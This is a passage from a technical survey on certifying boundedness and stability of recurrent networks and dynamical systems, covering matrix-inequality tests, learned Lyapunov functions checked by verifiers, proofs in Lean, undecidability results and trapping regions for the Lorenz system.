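For n neurons and n state variables, the one-step LMI is a 2n-by-2n matrix inequality, and P has n(n + 1)/2 unknown entries, or 5,050 for 100 neurons and 500,500 for 1,000. The dynamic constraints add 2nN stored values to the state. With 100 neurons and N = 3, the extended state has 700 entries, and P alone has 245,350 unknowns. A standard interior-point solver works with a dense square matrix that has one row per unknown. For this P, that matrix would take about 480 gigabytes, before counting the multipliers.

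The complete set of ReLU constraints grows even faster. A network of twenty neurons requires more than a million copositivity conditions, and checking just one is computationally hard in general. Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace each condition with a sufficient one that solvers can handle, and the replacement is exact only up to dimension four. Tighter sufficient conditions exist, but Ebihara and colleagues say these grow prohibitively large for networks of realistic size, and they plan to try first-order solvers, which need less computation.

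The timings in these comparisons come from very small problems, with no more than six neurons in any of the ReLU examples. For the two-neuron example of 2026, the dynamic ReLU test took 0.46 seconds at N = 0 and 1.3 seconds at N = 3. The diagonal P of D'Amico and colleagues has just one unknown per neuron for a plain network, but it takes into account only how steep the activations can be.

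## Learned Lyapunov functions checked by software

A linear matrix inequality can only find a quadratic V, and some systems need a V of another shape. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) tests its software on one such system, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂. Every solution converges to the origin, but no polynomial V proves this for the whole plane. A neural network is a more flexible choice for V.

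The usual way to find such a network is a loop of training and checking:

1. Sample states from a bounded region and train a network V on them, with a penalty wherever V fails to be positive or fails to fall.
2. Run a verifier, a program that reasons about whole regions instead of single points, to search for a state where one of the inequalities fails.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, add it to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, V is a certificate.

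Control engineers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The second step is needed because samples alone can't prove that V falls at unsampled states. In the running example, V = |x| falls at the states 4, 4.5 and 5, but it rises at 3.95, where the next state is about 3.974. Denser sampling shrinks the gaps between samples but doesn't eliminate them.

Training can also aim at a particular function. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, start from the sum used in the converse theorems, which adds up a function of the distance to the target set along the whole future trajectory. If S(x) is this sum and s(x) is its first term, then w(x) = 1 − e^(−S(x)) lies between 0 and 1 and, without disturbances, satisfies

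1 − w(x) = e^(−s(x)) (1 − w(f(x))).

They estimate w by simulating 500 or 1,000 steps, fit a network to the estimates, and penalise violations of the equation. The estimates only have to be roughly right, because the verifier checks the trained network afterwards.

### The shell check

To check a drift condition by software, choose a box of states, two levels c₁ < c₂ and a small ε > 0. The inner set contains the states in the box where V ≤ c₁, and the outer set contains those where V ≤ c₂. The region between them is the shell. The verifier has to prove two statements:

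- If x is in the box and c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, then V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε and f(x) is in the box.
- If x is in the box and V(x) ≤ c₁, then V(f(x)) ≤ c₂ and f(x) is in the box.

No trajectory can then leave the outer set, and every trajectory that starts there reaches the inner set within (c₂ − c₁)/ε + 1 steps. This is the drift theorem on a bounded region, with c₂ limiting how far one step from the inner set can go. f(x) must stay in the box because a trained network can have small values far outside the checked region.

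The second statement guards against jumps like those of the map f(x) = max(x/2, 10 − 10|x|) from the general theorem. With V = |x| and c₁ = 1, the check fails for c₂ = 5, because f(0) = 10, and succeeds for c₂ = 10.

Serry and colleagues use this check but also require that the inequalities hold for every allowed disturbance and that the inner set lie in a region from which all trajectories are already known to converge to the target. They say that finding such a region in general is an open problem when the target contains no attracting equilibrium. A proof of boundedness doesn't need the inner set to lie in such a region, because trajectories can do anything in the inner set as long as they don't jump too far.

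*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version without a shell for bounded disturbances. Its condition has the same form as the inequality V(f(x)) ≤ λV(x) + c. The set where V ≤ r is forward-invariant if this condition holds throughout the set, the next state stays in the box, and c/(1 − λ) ≤ r.

### The running example by intervals

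The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. In the running example, V = |x|, the inner set is |x| ≤ 4.5 and the outer set is |x| ≤ 5. For x in [4.5, 5], the term 0.5x lies between 2.25 and 2.5, and 2 tanh(x) lies between 1.9995 and 1.9998. Their sum, the next state, lies between about 4.2495 and 4.4998. This whole range is below 4.5, the smallest value of V on the interval, so V falls. By symmetry, it also falls on [−5, −4.5].

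For |x| ≤ 4.5, the same arithmetic gives a next state of size at most 4.2495, which is inside the outer set, so the check passes. Two interval calculations have covered infinitely many states. The inner set also maps into itself, so every trajectory that starts in [−5, 5] eventually enters [−4.5, 4.5] and stays there.

Suppose we want the tighter inner set |x| ≤ 4. On [4, 4.5], the next state can be as large as 4.2495 and V can be as small as 4, so the calculation is inconclusive. V does fall at every point of the interval, but by only about 0.001 at x = 4.

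Splitting the interval in half lets the right half, [4.25, 4.5], pass at once because 4.2495 is less than 4.25, but the left half has to be split again. After eight splits, the leftmost piece is [4, 4.002], which also passes, so nine pieces cover the interval. A shell that started closer to the equilibrium, which is at 3.997, would need more splits, and one that contained the equilibrium could never pass. Choosing 4.5 as the inner level avoids the problem but makes the bound slightly larger.

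### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

Interval arithmetic did badly on [4, 4.5] because it treated V(x) and V(f(x)) as unrelated. It compared the largest next state, which comes from x = 4.5, with the smallest present state, x = 4. A straight-line bound keeps the connection. For positive x, tanh lies below each of its tangents, and the tangent at 4 gives

x − f(x) = 0.5x − 2 tanh(x) ≥ 0.0013 + 0.497(x − 4).

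The right side is positive for every x ≥ 4, so one calculation does what took nine pieces before.

The program α,β-CROWN does this automatically for large formulas. As Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, the user writes the quantity that must be positive, such as V(x) − V(f(x)), as a graph of elementary operations. For a given box, the program bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions. For example, a ReLU whose input v ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 lies below the line u(v − l)/(u − l) and above any line αv with α between 0 and 1. The program can adjust α to tighten the result. It combines the bounds, working backwards from the output, into a single linear function aᵀx + b that never exceeds the original quantity in the box. The minimum of this function over the box has a simple formula, and if that minimum is positive, the original quantity is positive throughout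 the box.

The program first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, because one state that violates the Lyapunov condition is enough to reject the candidate function. If it finds none, it tries to prove the condition over a box of states using a linear bound. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the box in two and tries again, which is called branch-and-bound. It can split the longest side or the side along which the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at the same time.

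The program accepts only boxes, but the shell is usually curved. So the user asks it to prove that, for every x in the box, V falls or V(x) < c₁ or V(x) > c₂.

Serry and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on four systems with two or three state variables, including a model of two connected power generators and a rigid rod moved by a motor. Their networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 tanh neurons. With the full range of disturbances, verification took between 19.5 and 43 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. The regions were small. For the generators, the box extended 0.7 in each direction from the equilibrium. They also tested networks trained without disturbances on three systems, and in two of them the networks failed verification when disturbances were included.

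Li and colleagues note that counterexample training often needs a specially designed starting network, and that the result can be hard to verify even if it is correct. One remedy is to train V to raise the verifier's proven lower bound, which is differentiable in V's weights, instead of the values at sampled states. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane, this produced a model that took a fifth of the time to verify.

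### Solvers and exact enumeration

An older approach uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. One such solver, dReal, accepts formulas with functions such as tanh and sine. The user enters the negation of the claim, for example that some state x in the shell has V(f(x)) > V(x) − ε. If dReal reports that the formula has no solution, the claim is proved. If it reports a solution, the claim may still be true, because dReal allows a small numerical tolerance and the solution may satisfy only a slightly relaxed formula.

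This tolerance is a problem in stability proofs because both V and its rate of decrease go to zero at the equilibrium. The tools therefore leave out a small region around the equilibrium. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, the region's radius is about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil and 10⁻² for LyZNet, two tools that use dReal, and 10⁻⁶ for their own program, Hyperlyve. Leaving out the region doesn't affect a proof of boundedness as long as the region lies in the inner set.

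Hyperlyve makes V a ReLU network, which is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the state space. It lists all the pieces by starting in one and crossing its faces into the neighbouring ones. A linear function on a bounded piece has its minimum at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners shows whether it is positive. To show that V decreases along the solutions of dx/dt = f(x), Hyperlyve has to prove that ∇V·f(x) is negative. The gradient ∇V is constant on each piece, so Hyperlyve only has to bound f, which it does by branch-and-bound.

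Yarbrough and colleagues compared complete runs, including training, with a limit of one hour. Times are in seconds:

| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Pipeline using α,β-CROWN | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system above, on [−10, 10]² | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system with ρ = 0.5 | 3 | over 1 hour | 251 | 425 | 43 |
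| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | no usable certificate | 3,194 |
| Epidemic on 5 nodes | 5 | 112 | not run | not applicable | 10.3 |
| Epidemic on 10 nodes | 10 | over 1 hour | not run | not applicable | 77 |

With ρ = 0.5, the Lorenz system is not chaotic, and every solution converges to the origin. The times are not strictly comparable, because the tools used different networks and because LyZNet and the α,β-CROWN pipeline choose the region they certify. In a second experiment, several verifiers checked the same finished V. For the robot arm, Hyperlyve confirmed V in 143 seconds on a 64-core processor, while α,β-CROWN had not finished after an hour on a graphics processor.

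The number of state variables does not predict these run times well. V for the ten-node epidemic had only 107 pieces, while V for the four-variable robot arm had 3,010, and the arm's equations are harder to bound. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is positive everywhere except at the origin is co-NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case.

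They describe the whole domain as certified, which is too strong. Their tests show that V is positive and decreases in the domain, but not that solutions stay there. In the polynomial system, the solution starting at (10, 10) leaves the square immediately and reaches x₁ = e⁹ ≈ 8,103 before it returns. The tests guarantee boundedness only for solutions that start in a sublevel set of V entirely inside the domain. For the robot arm, even the domain is small, with angles and angular speeds between −π/8 and π/8.

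Hyperlyve's method doesn't carry over directly to discrete time, because x and f(x) can lie in different pieces of V. But if the recurrent network uses ReLU, V(f(x)) − V(x) is also a ReLU network in x. A program could then enumerate the pieces of this larger network and find the greatest increase by checking their corners, without having to compute bounds. Hyperlyve enumerated 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes for a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons.

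### Proofs in Lean

A certificate from one of these programs is only as reliable as the program, and it applies only to the network the program was given, which may differ from the one that runs. Developers usually export a model to another format before verification, and the conversion can change what the model computes. Most verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the running network rounds its results.

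In the running example, the next state after 4 should be 3.9987. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the numbers just below 4 are about 0.016 apart, so this state rounds back to 4 and V does not fall. A shell that starts at 4.5 is not affected because its margin there is about 0.25.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, address both problems with the proof assistant Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted core checks every step of a proof. The user defines the network in Lean, and TorchLean uses one graph of operations to run it, differentiate it and prove bounds on it. TorchLean can interpret this graph using exact real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. It includes its own interval and linear bound propagation, and Lean checks certificates from outside verifiers against the graph.

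The proof does not cover the fast code that runs the network on a graphics processor. George and colleagues treat its routines as external interfaces, so a theorem about the graph applies to the running network only if the routines compute what the graph specifies. Outside solvers are also unproved, but this is less serious because if a solver makes an error, Lean would normally reject the resulting certificate.

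### Recurrent Lyapunov functions

All the checks so far require V to fall at every step in the shell, so its shape has to fit the dynamics closely. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) relaxes this requirement for continuous-time systems. A set is recurrent if every trajectory that starts in it comes back within a fixed time τ. A recurrent Lyapunov function V over a set S is positive away from an equilibrium. From every x in S, the trajectory must also return within time τ to a state in S where V is no larger than V(x). In between, V may rise and the trajectory may leave S. The return time can differ from state to state, unlike the number of steps in a finite-step Lyapunov function.

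Recurrence is enough for boundedness, and this part of the theory needs neither an equilibrium nor V. If S is closed, bounded and recurrent, a trajectory from S never gets further from S than

F (e^(Lτ) − 1)/L,

where F is the greatest speed in S and L ≠ 0 limits the rate at which trajectories can separate. With F = L = 1, the distance is at most 1.7 for τ = 1, but the bound rises to 147 for τ = 5.

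In discrete time, if every state in S returns to S within N steps, a trajectory that starts in S always stays in the union of S and its first N − 1 images. This union is bounded if f is continuous. For example, under f(x) = max(x/2, 10 − 10|x|), every state in S = [−1, 1] returns to S within 5 steps.

Siegelmann and colleagues also prove that ordinary distance from the equilibrium is a recurrent Lyapunov function for every exponentially stable system, if τ is long enough. V then needs no training, and they only have to check the return condition, which they do with simulated trajectories. Suppose the trajectory from x gets closer to the equilibrium by time t. A trajectory that starts within distance r of x is at most r e^(Lt) away from it at that time. If the first trajectory gets closer by enough to allow for this gap, one simulation proves the condition for every starting state within r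 of x.

The discrete-time version for boundedness is easy to carry out on the running example. It uses 25 starting states, from −4.8 to 4.8 in steps of 0.4. After one step, each is between −4.4 and 4.4. Every state in [−5, 5] is within 0.2 of one of the starting states. The slope of f is never more than 2.5, so two states that close are at most 0.5 apart after one step. Every state in [−5, 5] therefore moves to a state between −4.9 and 4.9. The 25 evaluations of f and the bound on its slope prove that the interval is forward-invariant.

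Without the slope bound, the 25 evaluations would prove nothing. The method of Siegelmann and colleagues requires an L that is valid for every state trajectories can reach within time τ. L normally has to come from the equations, although they describe the method as certifying stability from trajectory data alone. The method also needs accurate trajectories. Their guarantee on the number of simulations assumes an exponentially stable equilibrium, so it does not apply to the running example. It certifies convergence only to within a small distance of the equilibrium.

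The maximum number of trajectories needed grows slowly with precision but exponentially with the number of state variables. In the most favourable case, certifying convergence from distance R down to R/1,000 takes at most about 9,100 trajectories in two dimensions and about 2 trillion in ten. An adaptive method may need fewer.

### From controllers to recurrent networks

The systems in the experiments by Serry and by Yarbrough and their colleagues are machines, epidemics and textbook equations. Some include a trained network, but only as a feedback controller, which chooses an action from the present state and has no memory of its own. The same mathematics applies to a trained recurrent network, and α,β-CROWN supports the operations in a plain RNN, LSTM or GRU. The main obstacle is the number of state variables. An LSTM with 100 cells has 200, and splitting a box once along every side would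 produce 2^200, or about 10^60, smaller boxes. Branch-and-bound may not need to split every side, but this is not guaranteed. If the input can vary, each of its coordinates adds another dimension to the box.

The proofs also cover only a bounded region, so states outside it need a separate argument. For gated networks with bounded inputs, the hand-derived bounds already provide one. Software could then search for a smaller region inside the one those bounds give, which would be most useful for LSTMs, whose hand-derived bounds can be very large.

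## Why a bounded network can fail the test

A network whose trajectories are all bounded can still fail most of the tests described so far. This can happen for several reasons, each with its own remedy.

### More than one equilibrium

The running example, x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 2 tanh(x(k)), has two stable equilibria, so it fails any correct test for global asymptotic stability, ISS or contraction. A better solver or a richer family of functions V would not help, because the system lacks these properties. A drift condition avoids this problem by testing for boundedness itself.

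### A class of activations instead of one

An LMI test that uses only the slope limits covers every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, so it fails if any of them makes the system unstable. Replacing tanh(x) in the running example with a line sx gives x(k+1) = (0.5 + 2s)x(k), and the state grows without bound once s exceeds 0.25. The class includes lines with slopes up to 1, so even a test for boundedness must fail if it uses only the slope limits. The test also needs a fact that distinguishes tanh from those lines, such as |tanh(x)| ≤ 1.

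Lowering the gain from 2 to 0.5 leaves this as the only reason the class test fails. Every trajectory of x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5 tanh(x(k)) converges to zero. But replacing tanh with the line of slope 1 makes every state an equilibrium, so the test still fails.

### Gate limits taken separately

The hand-derived conditions for gated networks use the largest value of each gate and the norm of each weight matrix, even if the network can never reach these extremes together. Take an LSTM cell whose forget gate is σ(6u) and whose input gate is σ(−6u), with an input u between −1 and 1. The two gates always add up to 1, as the two weights do in a GRU, so |c| never exceeds the larger of |c(0)| and 1. But each gate can reach 0.9975 on its own, so the general bound sets both to that value and gives e⁶ ≈ 403.

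The ISS conditions have the same weakness. Suppose the output gate of this cell is always 0.5, the recurrent weight U_c is 0.5, and the tanh term has no input or bias. The left side of the condition from Terzi and colleagues is then about 1.25, so the cell fails. Yet after the first step |h| is at most 0.5|c|. If g is the value of the forget gate, the next cell state has size at most

g|c| + 0.25(1 − g)|c|,

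which is always less than |c| by a fixed factor. The cell state decays to zero under every allowed input. A proof that keeps the relation between the gates finds this at once.

### The shape of V

Some stable systems have a simple Lyapunov function outside the family that the solver searches. For example, let x(k+1) = −2x(k) when x(k) ≥ 0 and −x(k)/4 when x(k) < 0. Two ReLU neurons compute this rule as −2 max(0, x) + 0.25 max(0, −x). The state halves every two steps, so all trajectories converge to zero.

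A drift condition with a polynomial V cannot prove even that the states stay bounded. A radially unbounded polynomial in one variable has an even degree d, and for large positive x one step multiplies its value by almost 2^d. A two-piece function works, with V(x) = x² for x ≥ 0 and V(x) = x²/8 for x < 0, because it halves at every step.

*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) describes a search that can find such functions. It looks for a polynomial V in the state and the neurons' outputs. In this example V is p² + q²/8, where p and q are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The solver proves the required inequalities by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Korda reports examples with up to 50 state variables and several hundred neurons. The method handles ReLU exactly but needs an approximation for tanh.

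Korda also proves that an ordinary polynomial V exists on any closed and bounded region if some twice-differentiable W(x) ≥ |x|² falls by at least |x|² at every step. Exponential stability alone does not guarantee that such a W exists. The two-ReLU system is exponentially stable, but near the origin any such W would be approximately a multiple of x² plus a constant, and x² quadruples when x is positive.

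### States and inputs that never occur

A global test covers starting states that users never choose. Consider

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + max(0, x(k) − 10) + u(k),

with inputs between −5 and 5. If the state starts at 0, it never leaves the interval from −10 to 10. Without any input, a state that starts at 21 goes to 21.5, then 22.25, and grows without bound. A global test must reject this system, whereas a regional proof on [−10, 10] takes one line.

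A bounded network can also fail a test that covers input sequences it never receives. For example, the state of x(k+1) = (0.5 + u(k))x(k) grows without bound if the input is always 1. But if the inputs in the data are all 0 or 1, with never two 1s in a row, |x(k)| never exceeds 1.5|x(0)|. We can prove this bound by adding a variable that records the last input, so that the proof covers only permitted sequences. The guarantee then doesn't apply to other sequences.

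### A weak test or an unstable class

If a class test fails because some activation in the class destabilises the system, only a narrower class will help. If no activation in the class destabilises it, a stronger test could succeed.

Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, found a way to settle some of these cases. They use the fact that every LMI has a companion problem, its dual, which has a solution exactly when the LMI has none. The main unknown in the dual is a positive semidefinite matrix H. If the solver returns an H of rank one, then H = hhᵀ for a single vector h, which consists of a state h₁ and a list h₂ of activation outputs. The constraints of the dual then guarantee two things:

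- Some function with slopes between 0 and 1 produces the outputs h₂ when the state is h₁.
- The next state, Ah₁ + Bh₂, is either h₁ or −h₁.

If it is h₁, the system with that activation has a nonzero equilibrium, so not all of its trajectories converge to the origin. Gyotoku and colleagues construct the activation by joining the required points with straight lines and keeping it constant beyond the outermost points.

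We can do this by hand for the running example. An equilibrium needs x = 0.5x + 2w, so w = x/4. With any activation that passes through (1, 0.25), the system therefore has an equilibrium at x = 1. The line from the origin to that point has a slope of 0.25, which is again the critical slope. In a numerical example with two state variables and four neurons, Gyotoku and colleagues found an equilibrium near (1.39, 1.03). The outputs of the destabilising activation never exceed 0.06 in size.

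"Destabilising" here refers only to convergence. The constructed activation is bounded because it is flat at both ends, and the method assumes that A has a spectral radius below 1. Every trajectory of the destabilised system is therefore still bounded, by the argument for a stable linear part plus a bounded part. The method is also inconclusive if H has a higher rank or if the next state is −h₁.

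### The O'Shea–Zames–Falb gap

The O'Shea–Zames–Falb test, which uses the Zames–Falb multipliers from the section on convex optimisation, was long the strongest general test for a single activation with limited slope. The control theorist Joaquin Carrasco conjectured that it was exact, meaning it passes every loop that is stable for all such activations. *Existence of Stable Lur'e Systems for Which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb Stability Test Fails* (Kharitenko, 2026) disproved this conjecture.

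The counterexample is a loop with the transfer function

G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6)/(z² + 1.8z + 0.9)

and an activation whose slopes lie between 0 and κ. Earlier work had shown that a suitable multiplier exists only up to κ ≈ 1.8408, and that some activation makes the loop unstable once κ reaches 2.1471. Nobody knew which loops in between were stable. Kharitenko's new test certifies stability almost all the way up. The table gives the largest κ that each test certifies when its constraints link N consecutive steps:

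| Test | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Shea–Zames–Falb | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| Kharitenko | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |

To exclude rounding errors in the solver, Kharitenko also gives a certificate in exact fractions for κ = 2, well inside the gap.

The new test uses more of what is true of a non-decreasing function. If v₁ and v₂ are two inputs to such a function and w₁ and w₂ are the outputs, and the function is zero at zero, then

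v₁² + v₂² + w₁² + w₂² + 1.5(v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) + 2v₂w₁ − 4v₁w₂ ≥ 0.

OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found this inequality, which no combination of Zames–Falb constraints and squares can produce. Kharitenko's test allows every quadratic inequality that holds when inputs and outputs have the same order. It must check each possible order separately, 720 for N = 5 and 5,040 for N = 6.

The gap matters for convergence, and for boundedness when the activation does not saturate. With a saturating activation, this loop stays bounded for every κ because its linear part has a spectral radius of about 0.95.

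### No algorithm decides stability in every case

Stronger tests can close particular gaps but never all of them. Let sat(s) be s clipped to the interval from −1 to 1, a piecewise-linear relative of tanh, and consider the network

x(k+1) = sat(Ax(k)),

where A is a matrix of fractions. After one step the state lies in the box [−1, 1]^n, so boundedness is obvious. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, prove that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for these networks: no algorithm can take any such A and always stop with the right answer.

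They show that a network of this kind can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has finitely many internal states and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The construction has four steps:

1. Two numbers store the tape, one for each side of the reading position. With two symbols, the digits 0 and 2 in base four can represent them, so that the symbols 1, 0, 1 become 0.202. Moving the tape multiplies one number by four and divides the other by four, and writing a symbol adds a constant.
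2. The unused digits 1 and 3 leave gaps between the codes of different symbols. The rule can therefore change from one linear formula to another without a jump, and compositions of sat can compute it.
3. An extra variable z acts as a switch. It stays at 1 as long as the other variables represent a machine that is still running. Otherwise z falls to 0 within finitely many steps and resets all the other variables to 0. Part of the switch is the function sat(2 sat(z) − sat(2z)), which keeps 1 at 1 but sends 0.9 through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.
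4. A larger matrix A carries out the composed functions one layer per step.

All trajectories of the network then converge to zero if and only if the machine halts from every possible configuration. Philip Hooper proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine does so.

The problem remains undecidable even if all eigenvalues of A are zero. Without sat, such a system would reach zero within n steps. Blondel and colleagues prove that with sat, for infinitely many n, there is a network that always reaches zero but sometimes needs more than 2^n steps. The same holds with any other computable function in place of 2^n. A finite-step Lyapunov function based on the length of the state may therefore need a number of steps that no computable function of n can bound.

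One procedure can confirm that any stable network is stable, but it runs forever on every unstable one. It first checks that the spectral radius of A is below 1, then computes the image of the whole box after 1, 2, 3 and more steps. It stops once the image lies strictly inside the box, because sat then has no further effect and the linear system decays. Searching for nonzero equilibria and cycles at the same time does not always reveal instability, since some unstable networks have neither.

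Other classes have similar limits. For continuous piecewise-affine maps, which follow one of finitely many linear-plus-constant formulas in each region, Blondel and colleagues prove that stability is undecidable in three dimensions and decidable in one, but leave the two-dimensional case open. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) shows that stability is undecidable in two dimensions if the map may jump between regions.

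Korda carried the result over to linear systems with ReLU controllers, using the identity

sat(s) = max(0, s + 1) − max(0, s − 1) − 1.

It follows that no one can compute in advance how large Korda's own optimisation problem must be to certify a given stable system.

Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, extends it to model predictive control, in which a controller chooses each input by optimising over a short forecast. One step of forecast is enough. Suppose the system is x(k+1) = 2Ax(k) + u(k), and the controller minimises |u(k)|² + |x(k+1)|² while keeping the next state in the unit box. Writing z for the next state, we get

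|z − 2Ax|² + |z|² = 2|z − Ax|² + 2|Ax|²,

so the best z is the point of the box nearest to Ax, which is sat(Ax). Löfberg shows that stability remains undecidable even if the controller accepts only starting states in the box. The user then knows a bounded set that no trajectory leaves, but still has no general way to decide whether the trajectories converge.

### Deciding boundedness itself

Boundedness is trivial to prove for these saturated networks but undecidable for some other systems. In *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) consider the products formed by multiplying two matrices with rational entries in any order and any number of times. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether the entries of all these products stay below a common limit.

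The proof uses a machine that moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol it reads. It is undecidable whether some word makes the machine end in an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. Each symbol corresponds to a matrix whose rows sum to 1, so products of these matrices stay bounded. One further matrix divides the probability of acceptance by the threshold and restarts the machine. If the threshold is 0.5 and some word has probability 0.6, every repetition of that word multiplies the total by 1.2, and the products grow without bound. If no word exceeds the threshold, they stay bounded. The last step encodes all the matrices in two.

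The result applies directly to a recurrent system whose input selects which of two matrices multiplies the state. No algorithm can always decide whether such a system's state stays bounded under every input sequence. Blondel and Tsitsiklis derive the same result for a system without input that applies one matrix when a weighted sum of the state's entries is non-negative and another when it is negative. This update can be discontinuous where the sum changes sign.

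Networks with continuous rules don't escape. Take x(k+1) = sat(Ax(k)), where all eigenvalues of A are zero, and add one variable:

y(k+1) = max(0, y(k) + C(|x₁(k)| + … + |xₙ(k)|) − 1).

If a trajectory comes close enough to x = 0, sat stops having any effect and x reaches zero within n steps. After that, y decreases to zero. If x never reaches zero, the largest absolute value among its entries is always at least some r > 0 that we can compute from A. With C = 2/r, y then grows by at least 1 at every step. So all trajectories of the enlarged system are bounded exactly when all trajectories of the original one converge to zero, and no algorithm can decide whether they do. When the enlarged system is bounded, all its trajectories end at the origin, so ultimate boundedness is undecidable too. ReLU neurons can compute the whole rule, because |s| = max(0, s) + max(0, −s) and Korda's identity gives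 a similar formula for sat.

Following a single trajectory is no easier in general. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a system with a ReLU controller ever reaches a target set from a given starting state. This holds even when the network has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

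### What can still be decided

These theorems rule out a method that always stops with the right answer on a whole class of networks, but they still allow proofs for particular networks. As Löfberg notes, a general method must sometimes answer "unknown" or fail to stop, or else use only sufficient conditions. The Lyapunov tests in the earlier sections are sound methods of this kind. The hard cases in the proofs are networks built to simulate computers, so the theorems don't show how often a trained network is hard to certify.

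Complete tests exist for some restricted classes:

- For a linear system, the eigenvalues of the matrix decide convergence.
- For x(k+1) = sat(Ax(k)) with a symmetric A, Blondel and colleagues prove that the origin is globally asymptotically stable exactly when the spectral radius is below 1.
- For products of matrices with whole-number entries, boundedness is decidable, as Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out.
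- For plain tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs with bounded inputs, the answer is always "bounded".

Another option is to relax the question, as Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018) do in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. They allow the answer to be either that the system is stable or that some numerical error smaller than a chosen δ makes it unstable. If both are true, either answer counts as correct. With this tolerance, the problem becomes decidable for a wide range of continuous-time systems if the states and the time span are limited, but it remains undecidable without those limits.

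*On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for continuous piecewise-affine maps on a box, deciding whether any trajectory from one region reaches another within T steps is NP-complete in two or more dimensions. Every known algorithm therefore needs exponential time in the worst case. If the system instead rounds its state to a fixed precision at every step, the question is decidable even without a time limit, because there are only finitely many states. But 100 variables with 32 bits each have 2^3200 possible combinations, far too many to list.

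## Experiments with models of chaotic systems that are bounded by design

In a chaotic system, trajectories stay in a bounded region without ever settling down, and two that start almost together soon separate. Turbulent flow and the weather behave this way. Such a system is not globally asymptotically stable, ISS or contracting, but it can still be proved bounded. Small errors grow exponentially, so no model can forecast the state far ahead. Researchers therefore judge a learned model largely by its long-run statistics, such as how often it visits each part of the state space. These statistics are meaningful only if the trajectory stays bounded.

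### A trapping region for the Lorenz system

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the best-known chaotic system in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz.

For the usual constants σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, it has three equilibria, all unstable. To show that it is bounded, take

V = ½[x² + y² + (z − σ − ρ)²],

which is half the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Its rate of change is x times the first equation, plus y times the second, plus (z − σ − ρ) times the third. The term −xyz from the second equation cancels the term xyz from the third. The terms in xy cancel too, which is the reason for subtracting σ + ρ. What remains is

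dV/dt = −σx² − y² − βz² + β(σ + ρ)z.

Completing the square in z shows that V falls wherever

10x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 19)² > 963,

to the nearest whole number. The states where V does not fall form an ellipsoid around (0, 0, 19), and the point of it farthest from (0, 0, 38) is 39.25 away, near (0, 24.8, 7.6). V therefore falls everywhere outside the ball of radius 39.25 around (0, 0, 38). A continuous path can't jump over the boundary, so this ball is a trapping region.

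### The Schlegel–Noack test

The cancellation has a physical origin. In an incompressible fluid, the quadratic terms of the equations move energy from one part of the flow to another without creating or destroying any. Many simplified flow models therefore have the form

dx/dt = c + Lx + q(x),

where x is now the whole state vector, q is quadratic, and xᵀq(x) = 0 for every x. In 2015 Michael Schlegel and Bernd Noack published a test for this class. It measures distance from a centre m. With y = x − m, the rate of change of ½|y|² is

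yᵀA(m)y + d(m)ᵀy,

where d(m) = c + Lm + q(m) and A(m) is a symmetric matrix. If A(m) is negative definite for some m, the first term wins far from the centre, and a large enough ball is a trapping region.

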